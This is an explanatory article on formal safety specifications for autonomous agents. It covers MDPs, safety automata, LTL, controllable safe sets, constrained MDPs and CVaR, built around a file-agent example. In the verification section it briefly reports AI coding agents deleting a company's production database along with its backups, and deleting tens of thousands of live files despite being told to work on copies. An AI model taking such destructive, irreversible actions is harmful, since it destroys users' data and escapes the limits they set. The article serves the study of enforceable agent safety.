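# Formal safety specifications for autonomous agents: state-machine and value-function criteria

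## What does it mean to specify safety for an autonomous agent?

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over time without a person approving each one. Examples include delivery drones and the newer software agents that run on language models. A safety specification for such an agent defines acceptable behaviour precisely enough that a proof or a program can determine whether a given behaviour meets it. "Be careful with the user's files" is too vague to qualify. "Never delete a file while its latest edit has no backup" comes close, but it still needs definitions of "edit", "delete" and "backup".

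Most of the formal tools come from two research communities, which tend to write specifications differently. In formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that systems behave correctly, a specification is usually a rule that each execution either satisfies or violates. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, it is more often a bound on an average over executions, such as expected cost.

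Safety can mean more than following rules or staying within bounds. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) sorted the definitions they found into four groups: performing consistently, keeping within constraints, pursuing the objective that people really have, and accepting human intervention. Rules and bounds are both constraints, and an agent can respect all of its constraints while pursuing a mistaken objective.

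### The agent and its environment

The usual mathematical model is a loop between the agent and its environment. At each time step t = 0, 1, 2, …, the agent observes the current state sₜ, a description of the situation, and picks an available action aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ and returns a number, the reward, which measures success at the task. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including the computation of the agent's own reward. For an agent that manages files, the environment includes the disk, the backup server and the permissions on the agent's account.

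A Markov decision process (MDP) packs this loop into six items:

M = (S, A, P, r, μ, γ)

S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward for taking action a in state s is r(s, a), and μ(s) is the probability that an execution starts in s. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count.

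"Markov" means that the next-state probabilities in P depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a restriction on the state rather than on the world, so the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. This matters for safety because many rules concern the order of events. If the state lists only the files now on the disk, it doesn't contain enough information to determine whether a deletion would break the backup rule. With one more yes-or-no entry, recording whether the latest edit has a backup, the current state and action are enough to determine this.

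A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, possibly at random:

π(a | s) = the probability of choosing action a in state s

A policy that always backs up straight after an edit puts probability 1 on "back up" in every state where the latest edit has no backup. Following a policy produces a run, also known as a trace, which is the sequence of states and actions in one execution:

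τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, …)

The same policy can produce different runs on different days, since chance enters both through the agent's choices and through the environment's responses. Together the MDP and the policy fix how likely each opening stretch of a run is:

Pr(s₀, a₀, s₁, …, sₙ) = μ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · … · P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)

The product begins with the probability of the starting state, then alternates between a factor for the agent's choice (π) and a factor for the environment's response (P). The agent's designer controls only the π factors, so any safety claim about runs is partly a claim about P.

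### Discounting and the value function

A run yields a whole sequence of rewards, and to compare policies one has to boil the sequence down to a single number. Adding the rewards up works well enough when runs end. When they go on forever, an agent that earns 1 a step has an infinite total, and so has an agent that earns 2. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, repairs this by shrinking each further step's reward:

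R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now, and a reward 1,000 steps away for about 0.004 per cent. One can also read γ as the probability that the run continues after each step, because the expected total is the same if rewards are undiscounted but each step has a 1 per cent chance of ending the run.

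The ordinary value function is the average of R(τ) over all the runs that policy π can produce from a given state:

V^π(s) = E( r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s )

Here E is the expectation when the agent follows π, and the condition after the bar fixes the starting state. Some researchers stop the sum at a fixed last step. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) do this in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, but note that their main ideas extend to endless runs.

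Nobody has to list infinitely many runs to work out V^π. From the second step onwards a run is just another run from a new starting state, so the value obeys a one-step equation:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · ( r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V^π(s′) )

The value of a state is the expected reward of the current step plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

### The file agent

In a small numerical example, an agent edits, backs up and deletes files for a user. It must never delete while the latest edit has no backup. The agent starts in either a careful mode or a quick mode and never switches, so each mode is one policy.

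In careful mode, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step and never breaks the rule. In quick mode, it receives 2 per step but breaks the rule with probability 0.001 on each step. If it breaks the rule, it still receives the 2 for that step, then enters an absorbing state, which no action leaves and where the reward is always 0. The discount factor is 0.99.

By the one-step equation, careful mode has V = 1 + 0.99 V, so V = 100. In quick mode, the agent continues to receive reward only if the step passes without a violation, which has probability 0.999, so V = 2 + 0.99 × 0.999 × V and V is about 182. An agent that maximises expected discounted reward would therefore choose quick mode, where a violation is eventually certain.

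Without any violations, quick mode would be worth 200. The risk of losing all future rewards lowers that by only 18, because the first violation comes after 1,000 steps on average, and by then discounting has shrunk the lost rewards to almost nothing.

### Two kinds of criterion

A state-machine criterion accepts or rejects each run individually. It is either a set of states that the run must never reach or a safety automaton, which is a finite state machine that reads the run and enters a permanent reject state when the run breaks the rule.

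A value-function criterion assigns a number to a policy or a state and bounds that number. The number is usually expected cumulative cost, and an MDP with such a bound is called a constrained MDP.

The backup rule is a state-machine criterion. Every run in careful mode passes, and a run in quick mode fails at its first violation, regardless of the reward it earned earlier. If the user instead asked that the agent lose fewer than one file a year on average, that would be a value-function criterion. A run that loses a file would not violate it, provided such runs are rare enough.

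The term "value function" here covers two kinds of number. One is an expected sum like the one just worked out, usually with costs in place of rewards. The other is a worst margin, which is based on a safety margin assigned to each state. The safety margin is negative exactly when the state is unsafe. For a drone, it might be the distance to the nearest building minus one metre. The worst-margin value of a state is the smallest margin reached on a run from that state under the best policy. An expected sum can be acceptable even when a few runs end in disaster, because it averages over runs. The worst margin depends only on the least safe moment of a run, however safe the rest of the run is.

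### Specifying, verifying and enforcing

Specifying safety for an autonomous agent means deciding what counts as safe and stating it exactly. A specification does not by itself make an agent meet it. Verification establishes that a policy meets the specification, and enforcement makes the specification hold while the agent runs, for instance by blocking an action before it takes effect.

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for mathematical safety guarantees on AI systems. It separates the specification from the verifier and adds a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world. In an MDP, that description is mainly P. The resulting guarantee is that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. This may be a proof that no violation can happen or an upper limit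 on the probability of one.

So an agent can be unsafe even when the proof of its safety is correct. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), which presents a method for keeping an agent within proven limits while it learns, warns that a user who inadequately describes the environment or the safety property may believe in a guarantee that does not exist.

An accident in April 2026 shows how a sensible-looking rule can miss its purpose. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's production database with a single call to its cloud provider. The call also deleted the newer backups, which were on the same storage volume. If those backups already contained the latest changes, the deletion would have complied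 with the file agent's rule. A better rule would require a backup that the deletion cannot erase.

Sometimes the safety rule is adequate but the model of the environment is incomplete. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* relays a Reddit post, no longer available, about a developer who told a coding agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The test environment contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location. The agent's clean-up followed them and deleted 48,218 live files. A proof based on a model of the disk without junctions would have wrongly shown the clean-up to be safe.

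Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to estimate how errors in the world model weaken a safety guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a policy that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001, this bound falls to about 0.90 over 1,000 steps.

Enforcement, by contrast, can work without any proof about the agent's policy. The best-known method is the shield, a component that blocks or replaces actions so that a safety criterion continues to hold. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the designer computes the shield in advance from the safety part of the specification and a simplified model of the environment. The criterion then holds however little the agent has learned. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement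 Learning*, point out that the safety specification stays independent of the learning objective, so the file agent's owner could change what earns reward without changing the backup rule. They also caution that a shield protects only against dangers included in its model.

PocketOS had instructions for its agent but little to enforce them. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* concludes that rules in prompts and configurations do not work as enforceable controls, and notes that the cloud provider carried out the deletion without a confirmation step. A sentence in a prompt may make a violation less likely, but it does not block the delete command.

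A more basic difficulty in verifying such agents is that there may be no fixed π to inspect. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes an agent as a goal, a memory, an interface to the environment and a policy generator, which produces courses of action at run time. He defines a safety envelope as a set of safe states, which the agent satisfies if every state reachable under any policy the generator may produce lies inside the set. He concedes that checking all those policies directly may be intractable, and recommends enforcing the important rules in a small trusted mechanism outside the generator. Somebody still has to verify that mechanism, but this is a much smaller job.

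### Translation and verification

The backup rule favours careful mode over quick mode, and the value function reverses that ranking. Can a cost or penalty express the rule, so that its value is acceptable exactly when the rule holds? And can a rule that accepts or rejects individual runs express a bound on an average?

Sources differ on whether a reward function can express every safety requirement. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* states the "reward hypothesis", that goals and purposes in general amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. Taken literally, this suggests that a suitable signal always exists. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that safety specifications include bounded reward functions as a special case and can also express properties that reward functions typically cannot. Even within reinforcement learning, it is unclear how different specifications relate.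 Wachi and colleagues review seven common ways of writing a safety constraint and note that researchers have paid little attention to the connections between them.

A separate question is how to verify that an agent meets either kind of criterion. An assessor who knows P and π can calculate the answer, but assessors often have only a record of past runs. Someone who watches the file agent in quick mode for 1,000 steps has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no violation, in which case the record would look as clean as careful mode's. How many more steps would it take to tell the two modes apart, and could any number of steps show that the rule will never be broken?

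## What does a state-machine criterion require?

Once a run breaks the backup rule, nothing the agent does later can make that run acceptable. Computer scientists studied rules of this kind decades before anyone applied them to learning agents.

### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes two kinds of properties of programs in which several processes run at once. Safety properties state that something will not happen, and liveness properties state that something must happen. In the paper's first example, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. One safety property of this program is that the first process never adds a message to a full buffer. An example of a liveness property is that a program eventually terminates.

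Testing cannot cover every order in which the processes might take steps, so Lamport proved the buffer property with an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout a run. He showed that the condition holds at the start and that no step can make it false, so it holds in every run, however long.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave exact definitions. They identify a property P with the set of infinite runs that satisfy it, and treat a run that ends as one that repeats its last state for ever. In their definition, P is a safety property if

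every run τ ∉ P has a finite opening stretch x such that x followed by ρ is outside P for every continuation ρ

*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) calls such a stretch a bad prefix. For the file agent, "edit, delete" is a bad prefix, but "edit" alone is not, because the agent may still make the backup.

A liveness property has no bad prefixes, because every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies the property. "Every edit eventually gets a backup" is a liveness property, since an agent that has put off the backup for a year could still make it tomorrow. "Every edit gets a backup within ten steps" is a safety property, because once an edit has gone ten steps without a backup, no continuation can satisfy it.

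A finite log can show that an agent broke a safety property, but it can never show that the agent broke a liveness property.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Suppose the user wants a backup to happen eventually, with no deletions before it. The ban on early deletions is the safety part, and the eventual backup is the liveness part. A state-machine criterion covers only the safety part, so an agent that never touches a file satisfies it. The incentive to do any work must come from elsewhere, usually the reward.

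### The safety automaton

To check a run against a safety property step by step, one needs a machine that remembers just enough of the past. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, define a safety automaton by five items:

A = (Q, q₀, F, Σ, N)

Q is a finite set of automaton states, q₀ is the starting state, and F is the subset of Q that counts as safe. Σ is the set of symbols that the automaton can read, which for the file agent are its actions. N(q, σ) is the next automaton state after reading symbol σ in state q. In a safety automaton, N(q, σ) can be in F only if q is in F, so once the automaton leaves F, it never returns. The automaton accepts a run if it stays in F throughout.

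For a single file, the backup rule needs three automaton states. "Saved" means that the latest edit has a backup, "unsaved" means that it has none, and "violated" is the permanent reject state. The automaton starts in "saved", and F contains "saved" and "unsaved".

| Current state | after "edit" | after "back up" | after "delete" |
|---|---|---|---|
| saved | unsaved | saved | saved |
| unsaved | unsaved | saved | violated |
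| violated | violated | violated | violated |

On the run "edit, back up, delete", the automaton goes from "saved" to "unsaved", back to "saved", and stays there, so it accepts. On the run "edit, back up, edit, delete", it goes from "saved" to "unsaved", "saved", "unsaved" and finally "violated", so it rejects. The backup in the second run doesn't include the second edit, which moved the automaton back to "unsaved".

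Some definitions omit the reject state. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) uses an automaton with no transition for a forbidden symbol, so it gets stuck and the run fails. This is equivalent to having a reject state.

Because Q is finite, the automaton cannot check every safety property. For example, checking that deletions never outnumber backups requires tracking the difference between the two counts, which can grow without bound. If the agent can make at most 100 backups in a run, a finite automaton can check this property.

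### Writing the rule in temporal logic

Drawing automata by hand becomes laborious as rules multiply, and people often write a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) instead. Araki, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The Logical Options Framework*, who use LTL to give instructions to robots, chose it because it is close to natural language and engineers find it easier than designing automata. LTL adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Two of them matter most here:

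- G φ ("always φ") holds if φ is true now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds if ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that.

In LTL, "until" requires the second event to happen. In everyday English, "don't delete the file until you've backed it up" allows the agent to leave the file alone for ever. The LTL formula "¬delete U backup", where ¬ means "not", does not. To permit leaving the file alone, the backup rule needs a second option:

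φ = G (edit → ψ), where ψ = (¬delete U backup) ∨ G ¬delete

In words: after every edit, either there is no deletion until a backup happens, or there is no deletion at all.

One can turn this formula into an automaton by working out, after each action, what the rest of the run must satisfy. At the start, the rest of the run must satisfy φ. If the agent edits, the rest must satisfy both φ and ψ. If it then makes a backup, ψ is satisfied and only φ remains. If it deletes instead, no continuation can satisfy ψ, so the requirement becomes "false". No other requirements arise, so the automaton has three states: saved (φ), unsaved (φ and ψ) and violated ("false").

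Kupferman and Vardi show that an automaton that recognises every bad prefix can be doubly exponential in the formula's length n, so its size can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. They also show that, for the formulas people normally write, the automaton only needs to recognise at least one bad prefix of every violating run. Such an automaton is no harder to build than the standard one for LTL, which is exponential in n at worst.

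The smaller automaton may detect a violation late. Kupferman and Vardi give the example of a rule that p must always hold unless q is both true and false at the next step. Since q cannot be both, the rule is broken as soon as p fails, but the smaller automaton may not detect this until the next step. The delay does not matter for a check carried out before deployment, but a mechanism that has to stop an irreversible action would need to detect the violation as soon as it occurs.

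### The product construction

So far the automaton only judges runs that have already happened. To find out which runs an agent could produce, one runs the automaton alongside the environment model. This is the product construction. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state, and its transition probabilities are

P′((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = N(q, a), and 0 otherwise

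The environment moves as before, and the automaton follows along without changing any of the probabilities.

Suppose the environment state records only whether the file is present on the disk or absent. Editing an absent file creates it, and the agent can back up or delete only a file that is present. Two environment states and three automaton states make six pairs. The run starts in (present, saved), and an edit leads to (present, unsaved). Deleting from (present, saved) leads to (absent, saved), while deleting from (present, unsaved) leads to (absent, violated). If the agent then creates the file again, the pair becomes (present, violated). The sixth pair, (absent, unsaved), can never occur.

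The disk looks the same in (absent, saved) and (absent, violated), but the agent has broken the rule only in the second. Because the automaton state records whether the rule has been broken, a rule about the order of events becomes a rule about single states, which is that the agent must never reach a pair containing "violated". Kupferman and Vardi point out that every safety property reduces in this way to an invariant, the kind of condition that Lamport proved for his buffer. Model checking, a family of automated verification methods, can then search the product for a path to a forbidden pair.

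The product also preserves timing rules. Waga and colleagues describe a water tank whose controller must keep the level between empty and full, and must leave at least three time steps between valve changes to protect the hardware. The automaton has to count the steps since the last change, because the water level alone does not determine whether another change is allowed.

The drawback is that the automaton can become very large. Each file can be saved or unsaved independently of the others, so the rule for n files needs 2ⁿ + 1 automaton states. With 20 files, that is more than a million, before multiplying by the number of environment states.

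### How firmly must a policy avoid violations?

Since a policy can produce many runs, one could hold it to several standards. Chatterjee and Piterman (2018), in *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games*, distinguish "sure" satisfaction, where every possible run meets the requirement, from "almost-sure" satisfaction, where the requirement holds with probability 1. A weaker standard allows violations with probability at most some small δ.

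Sure satisfaction implies almost-sure satisfaction, but *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) notes that the converse fails. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin forever, heads eventually comes up with probability 1. An endless series of tails is still possible, so the requirement that heads eventually comes up is satisfied almost surely but not surely.

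However, "heads eventually" is a liveness property. For a safety property in a finite MDP, the two standards are the same. Any violating run has a bad prefix of finitely many steps. Each possible step has a positive probability, so the product of those probabilities is also positive, and any violation that can happen has a probability above zero. This argument fails for continuous quantities. For example, the probability that a drone's path passes through one exact point in space can be zero even though nothing rules it out.

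Sure satisfaction has a practical advantage because it depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. Waga and colleagues, for example, require the rule to hold whatever the environment does. An engineer who badly misjudges how often the backup server fails can still get a correct proof, as long as the model includes the failure. But the proof may not hold for the real system if the model omits a transition, such as one caused by a folder that secretly points elsewhere.

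Checking the δ standard requires the probabilities and usually a time horizon. In quick mode, the file agent breaks the rule with probability 0.001 per step. The probability of at least one violation in n steps is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which stays below 0.05 for up to 51 steps. Without a horizon, quick mode fails for every δ below 1, because a violation is eventually certain.

To find the best that any policy can do, let pₙ(s) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps from s. For an unsafe state, pₙ(s) = 1. For any other state, p₀(s) = 0 and

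pₙ(s) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · pₙ₋₁(s′)

Lu and Kamgarpour (2020), in *Safe Mission Planning under Dynamical Uncertainties*, use the mirror image of this calculation for a rescue robot in a building where fire or gas is spreading. Their automaton has a permanent hazard state, and they maximise the probability that the robot completes its mission without entering that state. The exact calculation must consider every pattern of burning cells on the map. Even a 10 by 10 grid has 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰, so they estimate the hazard's spread from random simulations instead.

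A bound on pₙ limits a number that belongs to a policy, so it is a value-function criterion with an automaton inside it.

### States that are doomed

Avoiding the forbidden states themselves is not enough, because an agent can reach a point from which it can no longer be sure of avoiding them. Suppose that the file agent can start a clean-up job that deletes the file two steps later and that nobody can cancel. While the job is running, the disk is so busy that a backup may fail. If a backup succeeds, the deletion does no harm. The product then looks like this:

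| State | Actions and possible next states |
|---|---|
| saved | wait → saved; edit → unsaved |
| unsaved | back up → saved; start clean-up → two steps left |
| two steps left | wait → one step left; back up → saved or one step left |
| one step left | wait → violated; back up → saved or violated |
| violated | any action → violated |

The controllable safe set contains the states from which some policy can surely avoid "violated" for ever. To compute it, one starts with all the states that are not themselves unsafe and repeatedly removes those from which every action may lead out of the set. In symbols, with U as the set of unsafe states:

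W₀ = S \ U

Wₖ₊₁ = the states s in Wₖ that have an action a whose possible next states all lie in Wₖ

Here W₀ contains the first four states. The first round removes "one step left", since both of its actions may lead to "violated". The second round removes "two steps left", since both of its actions may lead to "one step left", which is now outside the set. The third round removes nothing, since the agent can make a backup straight away in "unsaved" and can wait in "saved". The controllable safe set is therefore {saved, unsaved}.

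In the state "two steps left", the agent has deleted nothing and has not broken the backup rule, but no policy can guarantee that it will keep the rule. The agent's mistake was starting the clean-up one step earlier. A shield built on the controllable safe set would have blocked that action.

Whether "two steps left" is an acceptable state depends on the standard. The agent gets two backup attempts from that state. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 while the job is running, the agent breaks the rule with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The state is unacceptable if violations must be impossible, but acceptable if the standard allows a violation probability of δ = 0.05.

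The procedure always stops because each round except the last removes at least one state. A faster version works backwards from the unsafe states and, according to *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019), takes time proportional to the number of transitions. The result also includes a safe policy, which in every remaining state chooses an action that cannot leave the set. The sign of a worst-margin value function contains the same information.

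### Checking one state at a time

Even time proportional to the number of transitions can be too long, because a model with a short description can have an astronomical number of states. For example, if 80 variables can each take 70 values, there are more than 10¹⁴⁷ combinations. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, therefore ask only whether there is a safe policy from a given state. In their models, each action has a list of possible outcomes without probabilities, so "safe" means surely safe.

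In an earlier method for testing an agent's learned policies, the tester looks for runs that end in failure and then searches them for a fault, an action that may lead from a safe state to a doomed one. In the clean-up example, the fault is starting the job. To find faults, the tester must distinguish the safe states on a run from the doomed ones.

Schmalz and Jain compare several algorithms. The backward method, which they call Prop-U, has the best worst case, but it must start by listing all the failure states, and on their problems it ran out of memory doing so. Compressing the sets only postponed the problem, because the compressed representation grew too large after a few backward steps.

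The existing alternative, TarjanSafe, searches forwards from the state in question and can stop as soon as it finds a safe policy. However, it may explore the same states repeatedly by different routes. Schmalz and Jain construct a family of problems with d layers and 2d + 2 states in which TarjanSafe must follow 2ᵈ paths. With 30 layers, there are 62 states and more than a billion paths.

The new algorithm, iPI, also works forwards but stores more information. It starts with a candidate policy and follows all of its possible outcomes. Whenever it finds a state where every action may lead to another state known to be doomed, it marks the first state as doomed too and adjusts the policy. It repeats this until a pass finds no doomed states or it has marked the starting state. Every pass before the last marks at least one new state, so the number of passes cannot exceed the number of states.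 In the best case, iPI examines only the states that a small safe policy visits.

Schmalz and Jain trained small neural networks on problems that included stacking blocks, transporting packages and balancing a pendulum. They ran the algorithms on states that the networks' policies could reach, with a limit of 15 minutes and 12 gigabytes of memory. iPI decided almost all of these states within a second, including in problems with up to 80 integer variables. Across all the problems, it was about as fast as TarjanSafe.

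In a version of the game Flappy Bird, where a bird must fly through obstacles forever, TarjanSafe's running time on safe states grew exponentially faster than iPI's. On doomed states there was no significant difference, because both algorithms could stop early. Schmalz and Jain added the game to the benchmarks to expose TarjanSafe's weakness, so the result confirms their theory but is weak evidence of how often such problems occur in practice. The results do show that one can often decide whether a state is doomed in models with far too many states to list. The tester still needs a correct model, and calling a state safe means only that some safe policy exists from there, which may not be the one the agent has learned.

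### What automata express well and badly

Automata work well for rules about order and prerequisites, such as "back up before deleting" or "get approval before sending a payment". They also work well for rules that forbid even one occurrence of an irreversible act. Computing the controllable safe set then extends such a rule to earlier steps, back to the last point at which the agent could still be sure of avoiding the act.

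All of this depends on correct labels. An automaton reads symbols such as "delete" and "back up", and someone has to define which real events produce them. In Kupferman and Vardi's formal model, a labelling function does this by listing the basic statements that are true in each state. If the file agent's labels count only the delete command as a deletion, the agent can overwrite a file with an empty one and the automaton will stay in "unsaved". The label "has a backup" is also wrong if it counts backups that the deletion would erase, like the newer ones at PocketOS.

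Severity is harder to express. The automaton for the backup rule gives the same verdict on a run that loses one draft and a run that loses 48,218 files. Because "violated" is permanent, nothing the agent does after the first violation changes the verdict, so an agent that has already broken the rule has no further reason to be careful. A designer can write separate rules for drafts and for production data, but if the agent has to break one of them, neither automaton determines which one it should break.

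A safety automaton also cannot enforce a limit on long-run frequency, such as "at most one loss per thousand steps in the long run". This requirement has no bad prefixes, because after any number of losses, a long enough stretch without losses brings the average back down. An automaton can enforce a limit on the total, such as "at most three losses in the whole run", by counting to three.

Araki and colleagues represent severity with numbers defined outside the logic. In their framework, the safety part of a formula lists events the robot must avoid, such as driving into a lake, and a separate function assigns a penalty to each. The planner can then compare one violation with another, or with the length of a detour. But it may also choose a plan that includes a violation despite the penalty.

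## What does a value-function criterion require?

When each violation is assigned a number, a designer can limit the total. The standard way to do this in reinforcement learning is with a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, describes a CMDP as an MDP with several reward functions, where the agent maximises one and the others restrict the policies it may use. The post suggests that problems are, more often than not, easiest to specify with several objectives. The file agent's owner, for example, can ask for fast edits and few lost files without first deciding how many edits a lost file is worth.

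### The constrained MDP

A CMDP adds three things to an MDP: a cost function c(s, a), which is never negative, a discount factor for costs γ_c, and a budget ξ. The expected cost of a policy π is

V_c(π) = E( c(s₀, a₀) + γ_c c(s₁, a₁) + γ_c² c(s₂, a₂) + … )

V_r(π) is the corresponding sum for rewards, with the reward's own discount factor. The problem is then to

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ ξ

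Suppose each violation of the backup rule costs 1 and everything else costs 0. Careful mode has an expected cost of 0. For quick mode, the one-step equation gives V_c = 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.999 × V_c, so V_c is about 0.091. Quick mode therefore meets a budget of 0.1, even though a violation is eventually certain.

Definitions differ on how they treat the starting state. Wachi and colleagues average the cost over the possible starting states. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, requires the expected cost to stay within the budget from every state. If one user in 100 has no working backup server, an agent that regularly loses that user's files could pass the averaged version but would fail the stricter one.

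### Budget, cost function and discount factor

Lowering the budget shrinks the set of acceptable policies. With ξ = 0.05, quick mode no longer qualifies. Tomilin and colleagues trained robots with budgets of 15, 25 and 35 and found that tightening the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it.

The cost function determines which violations count as worse. For a speed limit, CRAX offers a binary cost, which is the same for any speed above the limit, and a hinge cost, which grows with the excess. If the limit is 2 metres per second, robots moving at 2.1 and 4 metres per second incur the same binary cost, but the faster robot's hinge cost is 20 times as high. If the cost grew with the square of the excess, it would be 400 times as high. Under a binary cost, a robot that cannot get below the limit does not reduce its cost by slowing down.

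Costs can also represent severity, which the automaton for the backup rule did not. A designer might assign a cost of 1 to a lost draft and 1,000 to a lost production database. But then any budget that permits the loss of one database also permits the loss of 1,000 drafts.

The discount factor changes the expected cost even when the agent's behavior stays the same. Quick mode's expected cost is 0.091 with γ_c = 0.99, about 0.5 with γ_c = 0.999, and exactly 1 without discounting. With γ_c = 0.99, an agent can meet a budget by postponing harm instead of avoiding it.

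A designer who sees this might discount costs less than rewards. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that if at least one policy meets the constraints in such a model, some optimal policy eventually settles on a fixed action for each state. Before then, its choices may be random and may depend on the time step as well as the state. This makes sense because the value of a reward relative to a cost changes during the run.

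### Seven formulations

Expected cumulative cost is one of several ways to write a safety constraint. Wachi and colleagues compare seven, which are listed below. U is the set of unsafe states, H is the last step of a run, and 1(sₜ ∈ U) equals 1 if the state at step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise.

| Formulation | Constraint | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative | E( Σₜ γ_cᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ) ≤ ξ | The average total cost of a run is at most ξ. |
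| State | E( Σₜ γ_cᵗ 1(sₜ ∈ U) ) ≤ ξ | The average discounted number of steps in unsafe states is at most ξ. |
| Joint chance | Pr( sₜ ∈ U for some t ≤ H ) ≤ ξ | The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most ξ. |
| Expected instantaneous | E( c(sₜ, aₜ) ) ≤ ξₜ for every t | At each step, the average cost over runs is within that step's limit. |
| Almost-sure cumulative | Pr( Σₜ γ_cᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ ) = 1 | With probability 1, the total cost of a run is at most ξ. |
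| Almost-sure instantaneous, fixed limit | Pr( c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ ) = 1 for every t | With probability 1, no step costs more than ξ. |
| Almost-sure instantaneous, changing limit | Pr( c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξₜ ) = 1 for every t | With probability 1, each step stays within its own limit. |

A limit that changes over time suits a car on a road where the speed limit changes. Wachi and colleagues note that the almost-sure formulations usually achieve greater safety but lower reward, because their constraints are stricter.

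Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez's example of a cumulative constraint is that an electric car must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. Suppose the battery holds 50 kilowatt-hours, and half of the trips need 30 and half need 60. The average is 45, so the expected cumulative constraint holds even though the car runs out of energy on half of its trips. The almost-sure cumulative constraint rules this out.

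### Limiting the worst runs

Between a limit on the average run and a limit on every run lies conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst runs. If α is the share of runs that count as the worst, then

CVaR_α = (1/α) · ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, for u from 1 − α to 1

Here F⁻¹(u) is the smallest cost c such that at least a fraction u of the runs have a cost of c or less. With 100 recorded runs and α = 0.1, CVaR is the average of the ten highest costs. At α = 1, it is the mean cost of all runs, and as α shrinks towards 0, it approaches the cost of the worst possible run.

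Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that has no cost in 90 runs and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but its CVaR for the worst 10 per cent is 100. This policy would fail a CVaR limit of 25. A policy could still meet that limit if a few runs exceeded 25, as long as the worst tenth averaged no more than 25.

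The mean cost limits how bad the tail can be. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) states that CVaR is at most the mean divided by α. With α = 0.1, a mean cost of 2.5 therefore guarantees that the worst tenth of runs averages at most 25. A designer can control the tail by setting a very tight budget for the mean, but this may exclude many policies whose tails are acceptable.

### Two policies with the same average

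Consider two policies for an agent whose runs last 100 steps and continue after a violation. Each violation costs 1, and there is no discounting. The steady policy causes one violation in every run, at a random step. The erratic policy causes a violation at every step in one run out of 100 and none in the other 99. Both average one violation per run.

| Quantity | Formulation that limits it | Steady | Erratic |
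|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | Expected cumulative; state | 1 | 1 |
| Expected cost of each step | Expected instantaneous | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability of any violation | Joint chance | 1 | 0.01 |
| Highest total cost of a run | Almost-sure cumulative | 1 | 100 |
| Highest cost of a step | Almost-sure instantaneous | 1 | 1 |
| Average cost of the worst 10% of runs | CVaR | 1 | 10 |

The two policies have the same expected cost at every step, so the expected-cost formulations cannot distinguish them, with or without discounting. The almost-sure instantaneous constraints cannot distinguish them either, at least when the designer fixes the limits in advance, because both policies can cause a violation at any step.

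The joint chance constraint, the almost-sure cumulative constraint and CVaR distinguish the policies, but which one counts as safer depends on the constraint. A joint chance constraint with a limit of 0.05 accepts the erratic policy and rejects the steady one. An almost-sure cumulative constraint with a limit of 10 and a CVaR constraint with a limit of 5 both do the reverse.

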